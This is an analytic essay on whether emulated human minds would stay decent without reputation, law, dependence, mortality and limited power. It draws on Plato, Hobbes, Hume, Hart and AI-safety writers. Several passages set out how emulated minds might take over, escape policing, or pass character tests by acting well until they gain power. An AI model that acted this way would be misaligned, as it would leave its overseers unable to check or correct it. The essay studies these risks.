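# Would Emulated Human Minds Behave Well Without the Social Constraints That Keep People Honest?

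## What keeps people honest, and what changes when a mind becomes software

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes making one by scanning a brain's structure in fine detail, building a model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave essentially as the original does. The resulting mind is also called an emulation.

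An emulation has to produce the same outputs as the original mind through the same inner causes, while a simulation only has to get the outputs right. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

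Convincing behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes a University of Washington experiment. The researchers turned a roundworm's wiring diagram into a network and connected it to a virtual fly's body through a second small network trained on the gait of real flies. The virtual fly walked properly, but nobody learned anything about flies or worms from it. A program could similarly pass for an honest person without having whatever makes that person honest.

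Human emulation remains distant. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, that of a male fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues place emulation of mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage.

A copy is a second running instance of an emulation, identical at first and diverging with experience. Forking an emulation splits it into two or more that then live separate lives, and all the copies descended from one scanned person form a lineage. A saved state is a stored snapshot from which an emulation can restart, and a backup is a saved state kept to guard against loss. Speed-up is how many times faster an emulation thinks than a biological person. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation experiences about 2.7 years in one day.

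### The human-safety premise

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulations would be safer than other artificial minds. Her argument is that a mind with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a more capable mind rearranges it more deeply. Most large-scale changes would kill us, so very few of the many possible goals are safe, and the designer of a powerful AI has to specify one of them precisely. An emulation gets its goals from the scanned person, so nobody has to specify them. Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs" and said they have our values.

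The last step depends on the human-safety premise, which is that people can trust a mind with human motives because they can mostly trust humans. Without this premise, it is no comfort that a mind has our values, because we may understand it well enough to know it is dangerous. Salamon recognized this problem when she said that emulations care about our survival, added "maybe", and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

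The hope that emulated minds would be easier to align with human values has drawn people into the field. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the motives for brain emulation, and their co-author Max Schons recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he started with this hope. He still expects a human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but AI has moved so quickly that he is now less certain this would help with AI.

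The argument requires only that emulations be safer than a designed mind with alien goals, and they could be fairly dangerous and still meet that standard. But that claim can also be disputed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, points out that researchers can inspect the workings of a language model much more fully than those of a brain, and that by the time emulations exist, researchers will have spent far more effort designing and testing language models. The memo adds that drugs and small genetic differences alter personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble a person after long drug use, or one who is "effectively drunk or insane". Even if engineers avoid such errors, the human-safety premise is in doubt, because people earned one another's trust under particular conditions.

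### Five constraints on an ordinary person

A social constraint is anything outside a person's own values that deters or prevents bad conduct. The five that matter here are reputation, law, dependence on others, mortality and limited power.

A bookkeeper at a small firm could move some of its money into her own account. Concern for her reputation holds her back, because every later employer would hear about the theft. She also expects to deal with the same people for years, and they can respond to cheating by refusing to deal with her again. The law threatens her with a fine or prison, which is deterrence, the prevention of wrongdoing by the prospect of getting caught and punished. If she steals anyway, prison can prevent her next theft by making it impossible, which is called incapacitation.

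She also needs other people. She does not grow her own food, set her own broken bones or keep the water running, so she cannot risk turning everyone against her. She has only one life, and someone she wrongs badly enough might end it. Any position she wins will end when she dies. Her power is also small, because she is one person who has to sleep, and to rob the whole town she would need accomplices, any of whom could refuse or talk.

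She may also leave the money alone simply because she thinks theft is wrong, which is her own value rather than a social constraint. An observer who sees only the untouched account cannot tell which reason stopped her, and nearly everything we know about people's trustworthiness comes from observing them while the constraints were in place.

### What software loosens

Four capacities of emulations bear on these constraints. The last column of the table gives something that might still hold the emulation back.

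| Capacity | What it changes | Constraint it loosens | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One person can become a whole workforce, and a victim may not know which copy did the harm | Limited power, reputation, law | Copies need hardware, and a test on one copy is informative about the rest |
| Backup | Destruction of the running emulation costs it only the time since the last save | Mortality, and law where it relies on the fear of death | Whoever holds the backup has a hold on the emulation |
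| Speed-up | At 1,000 times, an emulation has 2.7 years to plan while a court deliberates for a day | Law, limited power | Police and judges might run fast too |
| Freedom from bodily needs | No hunger, illness or old age | Need of others, mortality | Electricity, repairs and rent for computing |

Backups weaken the fear of death only for an emulation that regards the restored copy as itself. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy is the same person. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey that asked them about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that the traveller dies. An emulation that held the second view would fear deletion about as much as a person fears death, even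 with a backup.

It is also unclear whether a mind without a natural lifespan would behave worse. Salamon suggests the reverse, that potentially immortal minds might take fewer risks and plan for the long term because they have more future to lose. Loosening a constraint is therefore a reason to re-examine how these minds would behave, which could be better or worse.

### Two questions that people run together

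The human-safety premise is seriously weakened only if good conduct depends on social constraints and emulations would be free of those constraints. Discussions of emulation easily confuse these two conditions. If people behave well even when nobody can punish them, it hardly matters that an emulation can restore itself from a backup. If people do need checks, but emulations remain subject to checks of roughly the same strength, emulations should be about as safe as people are now.

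Researchers can study how conduct depends on constraints in living people, such as those who act anonymously or hold power over others. But a person scanned at fifty would bring habits formed by fifty years of constraint, and no experiment has run long enough to show how well those habits would hold up over centuries of experience. Researchers can't directly study how free emulations would be, because none exist, so they have to reason from hardware, law and economics.

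Hardware affects how many emulated minds could run, and how fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 graphics processors of the class of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, and cost around $40,000 an hour. All the AI computing that the memo projects for the end of 2027 would support about 5,000 such minds. Salamon spoke of billions of copies of a digital mind, and of emulations running at a hundred or a thousand times human speed. The memo estimates a maximum of about five times human speed, because the processors must synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond per step, which is roughly how long a single message takes to cross the network.

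An emulation on those terms no longer needs a grocer or a doctor, but it depends entirely on whoever pays for the data centre. The figures are rough, and the memo's author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices that contain the detailed accounting. The memo also cites an estimate that matching the brain's cognitive work would take about a thousandth of the computing needed for a detailed biophysical model. Cheaper and faster emulations may well follow the first ones, so the figures are best read as a description of early emulations.

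Low costs would not make emulations independent either. Shulman describes a competitive market in which employers and emulations keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs. Wages fall until they just cover the rent of computers and bandwidth. An emulation that lives on its wages then needs its customers even more than the bookkeeper did, because it cannot afford to keep running if it falls behind. A lineage that owns its machines and does all its own work has much less need of others. Copying therefore makes poor emulations more dependent while freeing rich ones, so the claim that emulations "escape social constraints" is too general.

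### Three situations

How an emulation behaves depends heavily on who controls its hardware. Someone else may own the machines it runs on, and that owner can pause the emulation, reset it to an earlier state or delete it. Salamon imagines a "Big Brother" who reboots emulations to keep their goals in a chosen arrangement. She compares the possibilities to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard can watch every cell, and calls the picture dystopic. An emulation in that position is more tightly constrained than any prisoner, and may behave well only for that reason. The worry is then how the owner behaves, because an owner whose workers cannot quit has lost one of the ordinary reasons for treating other people decently.

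An emulation that is a free citizen, by contrast, owns or rents its hardware, picks its work, signs contracts and answers to courts. All five constraints may still apply to it in altered form, and their strength depends on the details in the table above. If backups make prison and death less frightening, for example, a court might use fines or limits on copying instead.

An emulation, or more likely a lineage, could also come to dominate others. Salamon thinks a single lineage might take over through its economic strength or by hacking. Shulman describes a government that copies one saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. An ordinary ruler depends on soldiers who might refuse an order, but this government could choose a saved state that had already shown it would obey, so limited power would no longer constrain it.

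Some of the largest hopes for emulation involve this last situation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because partial progress would speed up AI, but it grants that a true human emulation would be a great help because it could raise its own intelligence and then somehow stop AI from killing everyone. A mind able to do that would be stronger than every institution that might check it. Safety would then depend entirely on the premise that human minds are safe, in the conditions least like those in which people earned that reputation.

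Emulations could also move between these situations. An emulation's record of honest work on an employer's servers is weak evidence of how it would act as a free citizen, and even weaker evidence of how it would act as the head of a lineage that runs the police.

There are four competing views on how much of the premise holds. The first is that human decency depends on being vulnerable and checked. Glaucon argues for something like this in Plato's *Republic*, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* comes near it, doubting that even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. Salamon leans tentatively toward the opposite view, that decent people would keep their values and stay decent as emulations. The economist Robin Hanson, who answered Shulman's paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, holds that law and trade could constrain emulations much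 as they constrain people. Shulman holds that saved and tested copies could replace social constraints, especially in what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

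## The case that human decency depends on being vulnerable and checked

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates what most people think justice is. On this account, the best life is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to be wronged and unable to retaliate. Most people are too weak to be sure of getting away with it, and they fear being wronged, so they agree on laws against wronging each other. They accept these laws only out of weakness, and a man who could do as he liked would be mad to agree to them.

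Glaucon illustrates this with Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges gets himself sent to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike.

Gyges's ring removes only two of the bookkeeper's five constraints, reputation and law, because nobody can blame or arrest a man they can't see. He still needs to eat and can still be killed. A rich lineage with backups might be freer than Gyges, but an emulation on someone else's machines might be much less free, because the owner could log everything it does.

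Glaucon says he does not hold this view and wants Socrates to refute it. His brother Adeimantus allows exceptions for people with a god-given hatred of injustice or real knowledge of it. The story is also only a prediction about what people would do. Glaucon's test of whether a man is just for justice's sake is more useful. We would have to strip him of every reward for being just, including his good name, and let everyone think him wicked until he dies. Hardly any of the people whose decency supports the human-safety premise have been through anything like that.

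### Good motives without a common power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes reaches a similarly bleak conclusion without assuming that everyone wants to do wrong. He starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with allies. Nobody is safe through strength alone, and people who want the same thing become enemies. Some would be content to live within modest bounds, but they can't rely on their neighbours to do the same, so their safest course is to overpower them first. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and thinks it causes war alongside greed and touchiness about reputation. Without a power that keeps everyone in awe, he argues, there is no farming or trade, and people live in constant fear of violent death.

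Hobbes invites anyone who doubts this to look at his own habits. The doubter travels armed, locks his doors at night, and locks his chests against his servants and children, though he knows that laws and armed officers protect him. Hobbes adds that neither he nor the doubter accuses human nature, since desires are not sinful in themselves.

The argument from distrust should most worry supporters of emulation, because the human-safety premise is about motives and this argument applies even when everyone's motives are good. Suppose two lineages descend from two thoroughly decent people, and each could turn its spare computers into an army of copies within a day. Neither wants a war, but each knows that the other could prepare for one before any outsider noticed, and that whichever waits may lose the chance to act. Hobbes thought that kings already lived like this, with guns on their frontiers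 and spies among their neighbours, because no one had authority over them.

### Whom justice protects

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that justice, meaning rules of property and fair dealing, exists only because it is useful. He tests the claim by imagining circumstances in which it would not be. Nobody would bother with ownership if nature supplied everything without limit, or need a binding promise if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. Hume also thinks that survivors of a shipwreck are allowed to grab whatever floats, no matter who owns it.

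Hume then imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment, however badly we treated it. He thinks common humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and our kindness would be their only protection.

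Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that this condition was new. Hume had said in his earlier *Treatise* that justice requires moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. The *Enquiry* adds a limit on inequality, which Baier describes as a modified borrowing from Hobbes.

Biological people could end up as Hume's powerless creatures if they lived beside a lineage of emulations that thought a thousand times faster and controlled the police. An emulation could also end up as one if its owner could pause or delete it. The powerful side might resemble another creature Hume imagines, a person who contains everything needed to survive and reproduce. He concludes that such a solitary creature would be incapable of justice and would put itself first on every occasion. A lineage that owns its machines, does all its own work and multiplies by copying comes close to that description.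 The fit isn't exact, because the scanned person grew up among other people, unlike Hume's solitary creature.

Hume's own examples are mixed on how much protection kindness offers. He says Europeans were so much stronger than the native peoples of America that they imagined themselves in this position, and they abandoned humanity along with justice. But he also says that men everywhere are strong enough to keep women in subjection, and that women commonly win a share of society's rights anyway, through charm and persuasion. That was a rosy description of 1751, but it allows that affection can restrain power.

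Hume is mainly arguing about where duties of justice stop, and he predicts much less about how people would behave beyond that point. He expects the duty of gentleness to survive, and elsewhere in the *Enquiry* he answers a clever knave who proposes to cheat whenever it is safe. His argument damages the human-safety premise because it implies that the weak could rely only on the character of the strong.

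### Hart's five facts

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses this style of reasoning in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He lists five plain facts about human beings and derives from them the rules any society must have if its members want to go on living. As Hart stresses, each fact could have been otherwise, and emulation would change some of them.

The first fact is that people can hurt and kill one another, which is why every society restricts violence. Hart notes that some animals have shells that make them nearly immune to attack by their own kind, and says that if humans became like them, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish. Backups make this vulnerability less serious for an emulation that regards the restored copy as itself and keeps its saved states where enemies can't reach them. An emulation without such control is more vulnerable,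 because a thief who steals a saved state can run the victim and try to make it talk, then restart it after each attempt. An emulation protected by backups would therefore lose its selfish reason for wanting a ban on killing, while its neighbours, including biological people who are as easy to kill as ever, would still badly need one.

Emulation could remove approximate equality altogether. Hart observes that nobody is strong enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Copies in a lineage can help one another and sleep in shifts. Hart also considers people who are immensely stronger than the rest and need less rest, and says that they might have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. In the resulting society, he says, punishment would fail because the offenders might be stronger than everyone who supported the law. The weak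 would submit to strong men in return for protection, and the strong men would sometimes fight and sometimes keep an uneasy peace, with rules only for matters that neither side thought worth a war.

But that outcome requires very unequal access to computers. The slow and expensive early emulations described in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* would not dominate anyone. Emulations that rented similar machines might even be more equal than people are, because they would all think at about the same speed.

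Hart's third fact is limited altruism. He says people are neither angels, who would not need rules against harming others, nor devils, who could not be held to any rules because they would not care what happened to themselves. Emulation would not change this, since an accurate copy of a person would care about others as much as the person did. Members of a lineage might be unusually devoted to one another, as Shulman expects in a superorganism, but that devotion need not extend to outsiders.

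Emulations would also still face scarcity. People need property because food and shelter are limited and take work to produce, and emulations would need it because computers and electricity are limited too. Easy copying could make the shortage worse, since every new copy needs a computer to run on. But Hart also traces promises and contracts to the division of labour, which forces people to rely on others for what they can't make themselves. A lineage could train one copy as an engineer and another as a lawyer, which could leave it with much less reason to keep its word to outsiders.

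The last fact is that people's understanding and willpower are limited. Most people can see that everyone gains from keeping the rules, but all are sometimes tempted to break them for a quick advantage. A faithful emulation would start with the same weakness. Running it faster might help by giving it hours to think where a biological person has seconds. But clearer foresight favours good conduct only when good conduct is in the emulation's long-term interest, and a very powerful emulation might correctly foresee that it isn't.

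Of the conditions on this list, a typical emulation keeps limited altruism, scarcity and temptation, but a powerful one loses vulnerability and equality. A powerful emulation would therefore still want things that others have, but would have less to fear from taking them.

Hart nevertheless gives little support to the claim that only fear keeps people decent. He says that the law needs punishments "not as the normal motive for obedience" but to protect those who would obey willingly from cheats. Without that protection, obedience would be foolish. He also thinks that no government could coerce anyone unless a good number of people supported it willingly.

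Hart's remarks on slavery are more troubling, because he points out that a society has to protect some of its members from one another but does not have to protect them all. Slave-owners could be scrupulous with one another while treating slaves as objects. Hart's illustration comes from *Huckleberry Finn*, where Aunt Sally hears that a steamboat explosion has killed a black man and remarks how lucky it is that nobody got hurt. An emulation scanned from a person with excellent manners and many loyal friends might be just as considerate toward other emulations and, without any change in its character, give no thought to slower minds.

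### A disposition that waits for power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has proposed that power changes what people want as well as their incentives. He suggests that among our ancestors, a man who used power to take several wives and feed his own children first would tend to leave more descendants. Such a man could not win power by announcing this plan, and people are imperfect liars, so evolution could have produced young rebels who sincerely believe that the current rulers are corrupt and that they themselves would rule for everyone's good. Once such a rebel wins power, he enjoys it, and it begins to seem right to him that he should have more than others.

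The rebel does not plan any of this. The disposition stays inactive until he has power, so neither he nor anyone who interviews him can notice it beforehand. If Yudkowsky is right, a brain scan would copy the disposition along with everything else. The usual evidence of good character would then be of very little use in predicting how an emulation would act as head of a powerful lineage. Choosing someone famously modest would not solve the problem, because the theory predicts that many people are modest only while they have to be.

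Yudkowsky admits that readers may call this a just-so story. He also concedes that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, with strong pressure against anyone who rises too far above the rest, so the account needs reworking to fit how our ancestors probably lived. It also fits some of the worst rulers badly. Hitler and Stalin used their power mostly to gain more of it and to persecute enemies, and comparatively little for personal indulgence. A rival explanation is that ruthless people are better at reaching the top. If so, power reveals bad character more than it creates it, and carefully selecting the person to scan would help a great deal. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence about people who receive power without seeking it.

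Even on Yudkowsky's account, people can resist the temptation. He describes realising, as he wrote about his experience of a hostile newspaper article, that he could slant the story and nobody could answer him. The thought gave him an intense rush of pleasure. He recognised what it was, sat still, and after a few minutes it passed. He concludes that someone who has resisted the temptation should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power, as George Washington did when he declined a crown, rather than decide that he can now be trusted with it. A program to make one carefully chosen person's emulation supreme would instead trust that person with unchecked power.

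### Uploads that need policing

Roger Dearnaley applies this line of thought to emulations, which he calls uploads, in *3. Uploading* (2023). He argues that uploads would not be aligned with human values just because they have human values. Having human desires, as Stalin did, is very different from wanting other people's desires satisfied. If people were aligned with one another in the second sense, nobody would have invented locks or police forces. Dearnaley grants that most people, apart from a few percent who are psychopaths, have a working conscience, so they are not quite as badly misaligned as an AI that cares only about making paperclips. But he thinks an agent fit to hold unlimited power would have no selfish desires at all, and that even the best parents fall short of that.

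Societies cope with imperfect people because the legal system can handle people with ordinary abilities. Uploads could run fast, make backups, duplicate themselves and perhaps later merge the copies. Dearnaley concludes that an artificial superintelligence would have to run the courts and the police, and he suggests that it should be at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. Society could also ban some of the new abilities, or allow them only to uploads that gave up their mental privacy or accepted changes that made them more selfless. He would also limit uploads' voting power to one vote for each person originally scanned.

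Dearnaley thinks that only an aligned AI could make uploading safe, whereas supporters of emulation want emulation as a way around the problem of aligning AI. He also thinks that uploading without an aligned AI is more dangerous than AI by itself. Most uploads would suffer too, since a ruthless competitor who had improved himself further could dominate them as easily as he could dominate biological people.

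He doesn't expect cheap virtual luxury to help, because dictators also want admiration and obedience. He says they hardly ever retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

The essay is more convincing on the need for some policing than on how bad things would be without it. Its evidence that power makes people dangerous is the record of autocrats, which Dearnaley says may be a biased sample. His comparison with AI is a personal estimate. One reader replied that researchers with full access to an emulated brain could monitor and edit it, and might make it more trustworthy than an artificial network they understood less well. The reader admitted that this meant enslaving and experimenting on something like a human being.

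Dearnaley has kept linking to the essay in posts as recent as May 2026. One of them, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025), proposes defining human values through evolutionary psychology. In it, Dearnaley hopes for a theory of when people's values mislead them, for example in very unfamiliar circumstances. Living as a thousand fast copies would surely be one such circumstance.

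### From "constraints matter" to "conduct collapses without them"

None of these writers shows that a decent person would turn bad once the constraints were gone. Hobbes and Dearnaley are right that locks prove some people untrustworthy, but we can't tell from locks how many. If one passer-by in a hundred would try an unlocked door, and a hundred people passed each night, an unlocked house would get about one burglar a night. Everyone would buy a lock, even though 99 in 100 passers-by were honest. Dearnaley also remarks that the police in most places solve shockingly few crimes short of murder. He takes this as a sign of how hard people are to control, but it could equally suggest that a good deal of honesty does not depend on the police.

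Hobbes's better evidence is that people who have long lived under peaceful government can sink into civil war, so their habits evidently did not keep them peaceful. But civil war removes the law and also makes everyone afraid for their lives, and Hobbes himself blames much of the violence on that fear. A securely backed-up emulation might lose the law's protection without becoming afraid. Dearnaley's dictators cling to office partly because retirement could kill them, and one with a safe backup might be more willing to leave. Because vulnerability causes some bad conduct as well as restraining some, it is hard to predict what removing it would do.

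The reason people first adopted a rule is also different from what keeps a particular person following it. Hume and Hart explain why creatures like us have rules about property and violence. Someone who learned those rules as a child may keep following them after the original reason is gone, much as people stay loyal to friends who can no longer help them.

Still, the human-safety premise could fail even if nearly all emulations stayed as decent as the people they came from. If one passer-by in a hundred is dishonest, copying could turn that one into a million, and the honesty of the other 99 would then be little comfort. Small risks also add up across lineages. If each of a hundred unrelated lineages had a 5 percent chance of seriously trying to seize control, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would try is over 99 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but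 an attempt would still be likely across a wide range of figures. Emulations would therefore need some way of stopping the few that did not stay decent.

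## The case that decent people would stay decent as emulations

Supporters of emulation start with the passers-by who leave the unlocked door alone. The bookkeeper who could rob her firm may never have worked out her chances of getting caught. She dislikes the idea of stealing, is fond of the owner, has entered every receipt for twenty years, and thinks of herself as honest. Her conscience, affections, habits and self-image are features of her brain, so an accurate emulation would have them from its first day, even if no court could punish it. On this view, these traits are the main reason people stay honest, and social constraints mostly deal with the minority in whom they are weak.

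Salamon relies on this when she calls emulations a known quantity, since speed and copying do not directly change what a person wants. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue about running AI safety researchers as emulations, includes a similar suggestion that an uploaded human might plausibly come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Salamon reports that the vast majority in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation was the safer route to human-level AI, though people who attend such workshops are not a neutral sample.

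To show that emulations would be safe, and not just safer than a designed mind, supporters need a reason to think that emulated people would still follow their conscience without social constraints.

### Hume's answer to the sensible knave

Hume thought that justice exists because it is useful, which raises the question of why anyone should be just when injustice would be more useful to him. Hume raises this question through a "sensible knave" in the conclusion of the *Enquiry*. The knave agrees that society needs property, but he thinks one well-hidden theft would enrich him without noticeably harming society. He therefore follows the rule of honesty in general and takes advantage of the exceptions. An emulation whose crimes nobody could trace would have many more such exceptions.

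Hume admits that he can hardly find an argument to satisfy a man who feels no reluctance at villainy, and his answer is mostly about people who do feel it. He argues that honest people hate treachery too much to be swayed by money, and that they want peace of mind and a past they can look back on with satisfaction. In his view, a knave who is never caught has still given up a good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume adds that knaves who plan to cheat only in moderation tend to give in to a larger temptation and permanently lose everyone's trust.

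A powerful emulation might not care much about losing everyone's trust. The rest of Hume's answer doesn't depend on anyone finding out, so it applies to an emulation as well as to a person, provided that the emulation has the right feelings. The philosopher Charles Pigden thinks the answer depends almost entirely on this condition. He points out in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that Hume comes close to the tautology that people who care more about doing right than about money care more about doing right than about money. This doesn't defeat the case for emulation, which requires only that many people have these feelings and that we can find them. Hume believed that most people do have them, but he would not have relied on them to restrain a ruler. As Pigden also notes, Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone who designs a government should suppose every man a knave, even though he thought this false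 as a description of people.

Hume also concedes, more awkwardly for this argument, that the love of reputation keeps our moral feelings alive, because people who care how they look to others often review their own conduct. He suggests that we want a good name mainly to keep a good opinion of ourselves, and that we need other people's approval to "prop our tottering judgment". An emulation would therefore start with a conscience that other people had supported for decades. It might keep that conscience for a long time without them. Or it might surround itself with flatterers, or with its own copies, which would approve of most of what it did because they would have done the same.

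### Rules that people follow for their own sake

Philosophers and psychologists who study norms distinguish between incentivised and internalised ones. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, in Emotion Researcher, explains that people follow an incentivised norm mainly because of outside rewards or penalties, and an internalised norm mainly because of the rule itself. If the bookkeeper's honesty is incentivised, it should fade once theft becomes safe, but if she has internalised it, she should stay honest even without auditors.

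In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to measure how often people follow a rule when they have no ordinary reason to. Participants started with 20 money units and lost one each second while they moved a circle across a screen to a traffic light and then to a finishing line. The stated rule was to wait for green. Participants were alone and anonymous, going through on red hurt nobody and carried no penalty, and waiting cost them about half their money. Even so, 70 percent waited. The share was 58 percent among participants who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked.

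Those figures favour the optimists, but follow-up experiments suggest that some people keep the rule only when others do. In one, a new group said what they would do if various proportions of other people kept the rule. Only 20 percent said they would always wait, 34 percent said they never would, and 31 percent said they would wait only if enough others did. In another, participants watched the recorded moves of earlier players. Of those who saw six people jump the light, 55 percent still waited, compared with 77 percent of those who watched nobody. People who had seen violations were also somewhat more likely to break the rule later, when they were alone.

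The stakes were tiny, and the participants afterwards returned to a society with police. Honesty experiments where people can earn money by lying, and nobody can identify who lied, come closer to the bookkeeper's case. Still, the traffic light results suggest that "internalised" covers two kinds of people who look alike in ordinary life. Some keep a rule whatever happens, and many more keep it only as long as those around them do. Gross and Vostroknutov's *Why do people follow social norms?* also lists both internalisation and preferences that depend on what others do or believe among the explanations for good conduct in private.

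The difference could matter a lot among copies of one person. Suppose the scanned person keeps a rule only while at least half of those around her do. In a mixed town, neighbours with firmer principles would slow the spread of rule-breaking. In a town of her copies, everyone would start with the same threshold, so once more than half had stopped keeping the rule, the rest would have no reason to continue.

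### Choosing whom to scan

Because people differ so much, supporters propose scanning only the best of them. Salamon suggests using psychological knowledge to select candidates, along with institutions that reward good conduct. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, writes of emulating people selected for their "stability, loyalties, and ethics". A selection board might look for a long record of good conduct, including in positions of trust, such as a trustee who honestly managed an orphan's estate for fifteen years or an official who controlled a large budget without stealing from it.

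The obvious objection is that these people built their records under constraint, since the trustee had auditors and the official had prosecutors. A sensible knave who stole only when it was safe would have an equally clean record. Once people knew that a clean record could win them a backed-up life and a great deal of power, knaves would also have a strong reason to behave until they were scanned.

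The best reply is that social constraints are uneven, so the board can look most closely at how a candidate behaved where they were weakest. In Pigden's reading, Jane Austen's novels are full of people whose rank or charm protects them from the consequences of treating others badly. As he puts it, a knave who is reasonably decent to his equals and superiors can often exploit his inferiors without losing the esteem of anyone he needs. The board should care less about how a candidate treated her colleagues than about how she treated her cleaners, her junior staff, and the families of the confused patients she nursed on night shifts. If she treated these people well for thirty years, prudence is a poor explanation, because she had little to gain by it. The board could also rely on how she behaved before anyone thought of scanning as a prize.

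That reply is good enough to justify careful selection, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous case. Nobody's record shows how they would behave as head of a lineage that runs the police. If Yudkowsky is right that some dispositions stay inactive until a person has real power, the night nurse's patients could not have noticed any she had.

Selection also takes time. Shulman warns that early emulations might loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered to make them more productive. A company or state that waited until it could select trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to one that didn't.

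### What a good test leaves behind

Suppose 5 percent of candidates would abuse unchecked power, and the board has a test that catches 80 percent of them but wrongly fails 10 percent of the rest. These figures are invented, and the test is probably better than any we have. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are bad and 950 are good. The test fails 40 of the bad candidates and 95 of the good ones, so 10 bad and 855 good candidates pass. About 1.2 percent of those who pass are bad.

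The test therefore cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was. A second test of the same quality would cut it to about 0.26 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But a candidate who fools one panel of interviewers is likely to fool the next, since the same skill works on both.

This result depends on the test catching 80 percent of the bad candidates. If it caught only 40 percent, about 3.4 percent of those who passed would be bad. If bad candidates were indistinguishable from good ones until they had power, the test would fail 10 percent of each group, and the share would remain at 5 percent. The board would have turned away 100 people out of 1,000 without reducing the share of bad candidates.

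### A million copies of one person

Selection has different consequences when one selected person can be copied to make a whole population. If a million different people who had passed the test filled a million posts, about 11,600 of them would be bad, and the number would almost certainly fall between 11,200 and 11,900. If a million copies of one person who had passed filled the posts instead, the expected number of bad emulations would still be 11,600, but there would be a 98.8 percent chance that none of them was bad and a 1.2 percent chance that they all were.

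It isn't obvious whether a million emulations of one person would be more dangerous than emulations of a million different people. Seizing a country takes a lot of help. Among a million different people, the bad ones are scattered across offices where nearly everyone else might refuse an order or report it. If everyone is copied from one bad donor, the auditors and judges have the same fault as the people they are supposed to check. But some disasters need only one wrongdoer, such as someone who can release an engineered disease alone. A million different people would almost certainly include thousands willing to abuse their power, while a population copied from a single donor would very probably include none.

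A compromise would be to scan a hundred people and make 10,000 copies of each. The chance that at least one of the hundred lineages is bad would be about 69 percent, compared with more than 99 percent without the test. But a bad lineage would almost always face at least 95 decent ones, so some trouble would be likely but total failure very unlikely.

These sums treat badness as a fixed trait, which is too simple. Copies diverge, and perhaps only the copy that becomes chief of police would behave badly. Bad copies might also quarrel, since a million selfish people with the same tastes want the same things. Copies of a thoroughly good person could still all make the same honest mistake. If a clever argument persuaded one of them that a coup was the only way to prevent a war, it would probably persuade many of the others, and a test of character would not have revealed this risk.

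### Four thousand years of good conduct

In her talk, Salamon imagines a country four years ahead of its rivals. If its emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, that lead would give them four thousand years to design safety measures for AI. The plan requires the emulations to want roughly the same things at the end as at the beginning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. But nobody has lived for four thousand years, so we don't know how a human would behave after that long.

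Suppose an emulation has a 0.1 percent chance of serious moral decline in each year of experience. Over a fifty-year career, the chance of decline is about 5 percent, a risk we tolerate in ordinary officials. At a thousand times human speed, the emulation would experience four thousand years in four calendar years, and the chance would be about 98 percent. This assumes that the yearly risk never falls and that nobody recovers, and both assumptions may be too pessimistic. Restarting the emulation from an earlier saved state would also reduce the years of experience it accumulates. At five times human speed, it would experience only twenty years in the same four calendar years, with a risk of about 2 percent.

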